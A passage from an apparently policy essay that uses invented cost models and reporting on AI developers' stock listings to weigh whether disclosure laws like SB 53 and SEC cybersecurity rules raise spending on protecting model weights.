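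Developers do have a strong reason of their own to protect weights, because a competitor could use them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost a developer $10 billion, that an unprotected developer has a 40% chance of a theft each year, and that the first $10 million of protection halves that chance. In the simple model of the firm's choice, the results are:

| Losses the developer takes into account | Security spending | Chance of a theft in the year |
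|---|---|---|
| Its own $10 billion | $190 million | 2.0% |
| The same, plus $500 million from disclosure | $195 million | 1.95% |
| Its own $10 billion, plus $30 billion of harm to others | $390 million | 1.0% |

Disclosure closes only about a fortieth of the gap between what the developer would spend in its own interest and what it would spend if it had to pay for all the harm.

### Which developers answer to investors

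Most of the best-known American developers now belong to companies that file reports with the SEC. Google's parent company and Meta have done so for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June, as Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) reports, but has since moved the offering to the first half of 2027.

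Items 1.05 and 1C therefore apply to the listed companies, and Anthropic's first Item 1C section should appear in 2027.

A disclosed breach could cost a frontier AI developer's shareholders a lot of money. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. At that value, a 1% fall, roughly the average after a breach in several studies, would have cost shareholders about $20 billion. But a 1% fall is hard to notice in a share that can move 34% in a day, and part of it would reflect the breach itself rather than its disclosure. At Google or SpaceX, the AI models are only one part of a much larger business, so a breach involving them might affect the share price less.

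Anthropic's investors can sell their shares but can't outvote the seven founders who keep 50.1% of the vote (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Investors may have more influence when the company next needs money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the offering. If weak security added 0.1 percentage points to the interest rate on $100 billion of loans, the company would pay an extra $100 million a year.

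Private investors can also pressure a developer. OpenAI reduced its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion after demand fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The article does not connect the shortfall with security, but an investor considering a billion-dollar stake can ask for confidential security details that companies do not disclose in Item 1C.

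### Few companies, closely watched

Some differences make disclosure more promising for frontier developers. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release on his bill SB 53, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the companies covered as few and well resourced. In Britain, after firms faced the prospect of larger fines, security hiring rose mainly at those with large cash reserves. Large developers, unlike small hospitals, can usually pay for better security if they want it.

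Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a nonprofit or journalist can also notice when one of them drops a promise. A retailer that removes a sentence from its annual report is much less likely to attract attention.

Employees may be the most useful source of pressure, because they can see whether a security measure exists. Bommasani and colleagues point out that whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal acts, but a developer could break its own safety policy without breaking the law. SB 53 largely removes this problem by making it a violation for a developer to break its own safety framework, which safety staff can then report.

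The duty to follow the framework also makes it riskier for developers to overstate their security, so managers have a reason to check with their engineers before publishing. Those checks could uncover weaknesses the managers did not know about.

### How binding promises reward vagueness

The same legal risk encourages developers to promise less. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of missing a promised security test, and the Attorney General has a 25% chance of finding out. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the promise adds at most $25,000 to the developer's expected costs. That is too little to make a large company take more care or word its promises more vaguely. With a maximum of $50 million, the promise could add up to $1.25 million. The developer could avoid that cost by making sure the test takes place or by replacing the promise with "regular testing as appropriate".

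Larger penalties therefore work best when the law also specifies what a developer must promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation note that a company could comply with SB 53 even if it stated in its framework that it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risks. Such a blunt statement would attract criticism, which a company might avoid by being vague.

The group proposes a federal law that would let agencies set minimum standards based on the best practices in companies' own commitments. This would stop developers from avoiding liability by promising nothing. But companies that expected regulators to turn their voluntary promises into requirements would have another reason to promise little, unless they wanted the same rules for their competitors.

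### Effects of a few per cent and defence against states

The measured effects mostly concern ordinary security failures. California's notification law made web server software about 2% newer, and newer software protects against known flaws. In the study of hospital encryption, lost equipment, theft and fraud caused almost all the medical breaches. Hackers working for a government can instead use flaws that nobody has published, recruit an employee or wait months for a mistake.

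Protection against states is also likely to cost more. If a developer in the earlier example had to spend $1 billion to halve the chance of a theft, it would spend that much and still face a 20% chance each year. If disclosure added $500 million to its losses from a theft, it would spend about $49 million more and reduce the chance only to 19.5%.

Average effects are also a poor guide because a state that wants a frontier model has only a few targets and may choose the least protected, whereas criminals who want card numbers can move on to an easier shop. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of losing their weights if a state attacks them, and four of them halve that chance. The average chance falls by 40%, but a state that attacks the fifth still has a 10% chance of success. Detailed public frameworks might even help the state choose its target.

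The older studies provide some evidence on whether managers act when a law exposes them, since that does not depend on who the attacker is, but almost none on whether the extra effort would keep a state out. The distinction between criminals and states may also be fading. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws, so criminals may gain methods that once required a government's resources.

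### The case for starting with transparency

A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to achieve safety and accountability. The best argument for starting with transparency is that legislators can't set a sensible standard for protecting model weights until they know what developers already do. Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco industry as a warning. Cigarette makers hid their own research on smoking's dangers from the public, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on packets.

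But tobacco companies also misled the public about evidence that was already available, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency alone is not enough. A published framework likewise leaves out anything the developer redacted or chose not to write.

Transparency rules also let a developer update its framework whenever it finds a better protection, whereas a standard written in 2025 might require a protection that is obsolete by 2027. But the developer can just as easily replace a good protection with a cheaper one.

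Bommasani and colleagues also expect comparison between companies to create a "race to the top", since a developer that fell behind would attract scrutiny. But they expect this when outsiders verify the disclosures, so their argument supports disclosure alone less strongly. The first Item 1C sections looked much the same whether or not a company had weak IT controls, which suggests why verification matters.

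Low cost is a better argument for a disclosure-only statute. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers already produce much of the information for internal use, so publishing it should be cheap. A cheap rule can be worthwhile even if its benefits are small, but publishing itself adds almost nothing to security investment.

### The case for adding verification

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they regulate AI too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, with government bodies checking what companies say.

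Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need a stronger system for evaluating AI and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both recommendations matter especially for the security of model weights, because outsiders cannot inspect a developer's network and SB 53 does not require developers to report a theft that injures nobody.

Their conclusion develops the California report's argument more than it independently confirms it, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both documents. The reasoning is still sound. In the theoretical model of breach reporting, fines without audits achieve nothing, and a developer that expects no inspection has a similar reason to break its promises.

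A developer with vague promises and weak controls could still pass an audit. Verification would therefore improve security more if auditors also tested the defences or compared them with a minimum standard.

Independent experts are also scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This suggests that regulators, auditors and developers will recruit from the same small group, though it doesn't show bias. Each outside assessor who learns how a developer protects its weights also gives foreign states another person to target. Developers can reduce but not remove this risk by letting assessors work only on company premises.

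### What each view predicts

The three views of disclosure make different predictions about a disclosure-only statute:

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure raises security investment | Developers adopt costly protections before they have to describe them, even without a break-in | Frameworks get longer, but internal records show no new protections |
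| Disclosure alone changes little | Developers rewrite their frameworks but keep the same defences | A developer pays for a major protection because its framework looked weak beside a rival's |
| Enforcement and the terms of the law matter most | Security improves mainly where promises are specific and officials or auditors check them | Developers improve just as much where nobody checks, or ignore a large penalty |

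The second and third views lead to similar predictions until an official enforces the law. Illinois's audits, due from 2028, should help distinguish between them. If enforcement matters most, developers should fix weaknesses shortly before their first audit. If fear of exposure is enough, they should have fixed them by the time they first published a framework.

SB 53 covers unreleased weights but not training code, so researchers could also compare how well a company protects each. If the law raises investment, protection for weights should improve more than protection for code. The comparison would miss improvements that protect both, such as better control of staff passwords.

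The statistical methods that researchers used to study state notification laws will be of little help here. If each of five developers' security budgets varied by 20% from year to year for unrelated reasons, their average would vary by about 9%, which would hide an effect of a few per cent. Companies outside the laws may also be hard to find for comparison, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks.

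The best evidence will probably come from records showing when and why a developer approved a protection. A memo requesting money for a second approval system "before we publish the framework" would support the first view more directly than any change in the published text. The Attorney General could demand such records in an investigation, and researchers could interview security staff, as the Berkeley team did in 2007.
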